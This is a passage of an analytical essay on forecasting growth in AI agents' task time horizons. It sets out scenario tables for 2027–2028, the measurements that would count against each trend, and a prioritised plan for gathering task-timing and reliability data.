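Growth trends are easier to test because developers keep releasing new agents. Forecasters only have to say in advance which horizon, by which date, would count against their view. Greenblatt had expected that very fast progress might mean an eight-hour 50% horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes that month, so progress had been slower than in that scenario.

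*METR Time Horizons* offers a forecast that can be tested now, that growth will return in 2026 or 2027 to its slower pre-2024 pace of about threefold a year. The table compares several possibilities, starting from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026.

| Growth trend | May 2027 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, with growth in hours fastest in November 2026 | 73 hours | 79 hours | 80 hours |
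| Doubling every 7 months | 72 hours | 131 hours | 430 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 127 hours | 400 hours | 4,100 hours |
| First doubling in 3.6 months, each later one 10% faster | 133 hours | 580 hours | 55,000 hours |

If the November 2027 measurement could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a horizon between 200 and about 260 hours would fit both continued doubling every 3.6 months and an immediate return to the seven-month pace. A shorter horizon would count against the 3.6-month doubling, and a longer one would count against the seven-month pace. Below 65 hours, even seven-month doubling would look too fast, and an S-curve would become more plausible. Above 800 hours, growth would be faster than the current exponential trend.

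The forecast allows the slowdown to begin as late as the end of 2027, so a high figure in November 2027 wouldn't refute it, but another tenfold increase during 2028 would. Six months is too soon to tell an S-curve from a slower exponential, or steady growth from mild acceleration.

These horizons will be difficult to measure because a 400-hour horizon requires tasks both shorter and longer than 400 hours, and hardly anyone can afford to time tasks that long. METR could detect a slowdown with much shorter tasks by tracking the 80% horizon instead, as long as the failure curve keeps its shape. For a log-logistic curve with β = 0.83, the 80% horizon would be about 76 hours when the 50% horizon reaches 400 hours.

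The test should also include work that software can't easily score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fourth measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which limited the chance of detecting a change. A forecast about all agent work needs a longer record on a wider range of tasks.

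### What to collect first

Repeated runs should come first because they use existing tasks and need no expert timing. METR could take about 75 tasks close to each agent's horizon, run them on separate days, and learn whether a strongly rising hazard is likely. At the same time, forecasters should publish the horizons that would change their minds, which takes little effort but is useful only before the results are in.

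The next priority should be a carefully checked set of short tasks, with around 570 that take one minute and 450 that take ten. Timing each task once would take about 85 hours. Writing and checking them would take much longer, but they would provide direct evidence about high-reliability horizons, where the choice of failure curve changes forecasts most. METR should state in advance how many failures would lead it to reject each curve and how reviewers will identify broken tasks.

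The next step should be to collect more timings for existing long tasks, before any major effort to build new ones. This would take hundreds of hours rather than thousands, and would improve the estimates of κ, the horizons and the growth trend. Adding timed checkpoints to some of these tasks would also prepare them for the nested experiments. Developers should prioritize those experiments over longer tasks if they want to know whether splitting up work or helping agents recover from mistakes would make agents more reliable.

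Random samples from companies can be collected in parallel, since the companies would cover most of the cost and have their own reasons to want the results. New 100-hour tasks should come last. Before anyone commissions 175 of them, weaker agents should attempt ten-hour tasks, which take a tenth of the expert time. If those agents succeed on about 13% or about 6% of tasks at ten times their horizon, that result will provide a clear prediction to test with the 100-hour tasks.
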